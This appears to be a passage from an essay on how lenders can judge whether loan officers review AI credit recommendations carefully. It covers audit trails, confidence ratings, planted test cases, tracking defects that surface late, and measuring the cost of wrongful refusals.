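A firm that uses process accountability can examine these records. When the head of credit asks the officer about a sample of her files, he can see which documents she opened and what she entered without relying on her memory. She can then explain how she interpreted the documents.

Coney also suggests asking reviewers to rate their confidence before and after they check the AI's work. High confidence with low accuracy would indicate complacency. A reviewer who is unsure and often wrong may instead need help with the subject.

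Missed tests are evidence about managers as well as reviewers. If one officer in 12 misses an undeclared loan, her manager should talk to her, but if ten miss it, the bank should look at the screen, the training and the time allowed. A head of lending who has run such tests can also show a regulator what he knew about his reviewers and what he did about it. That would be better evidence that he took reasonable steps than completed attestations.

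### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Loan outcomes arrive late and are a poor guide to how well an officer reviewed the file. When a loan defaults, the bank can check whether the file already contained a warning. It should examine some repaid loans the same way, to find careless approvals that happened to turn out well.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that AI companies track the share of AI-generated work that later proves defective and how long each defect takes to surface, broken down by severity. A lender could do the same with approved loans. If defects took a long time to surface, the lender would need earlier checks, such as a blind second review in the week of the decision.

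Refusals leave a bigger gap in the records. Suppose an anxious loan officer turns down 100 applicants whom the AI recommended, and 90 of them would have repaid. If the bank judges her on defaults alone, she will look like an excellent reviewer, because she prevented ten defaults and the bank has no record of the 90 good customers it lost.

Credit agency records may show that some refused applicants repaid similar loans elsewhere, but only if those applicants found another lender. A bank could also approve a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse and see whether they repay. If it lent £2,000 each to 100 of them and 15 repaid nothing, the experiment would cost up to £30,000. The bank could include only people who pass the affordability rules, so it would learn nothing about applicants who fail them. It can check those refusals only by having someone else read the file.
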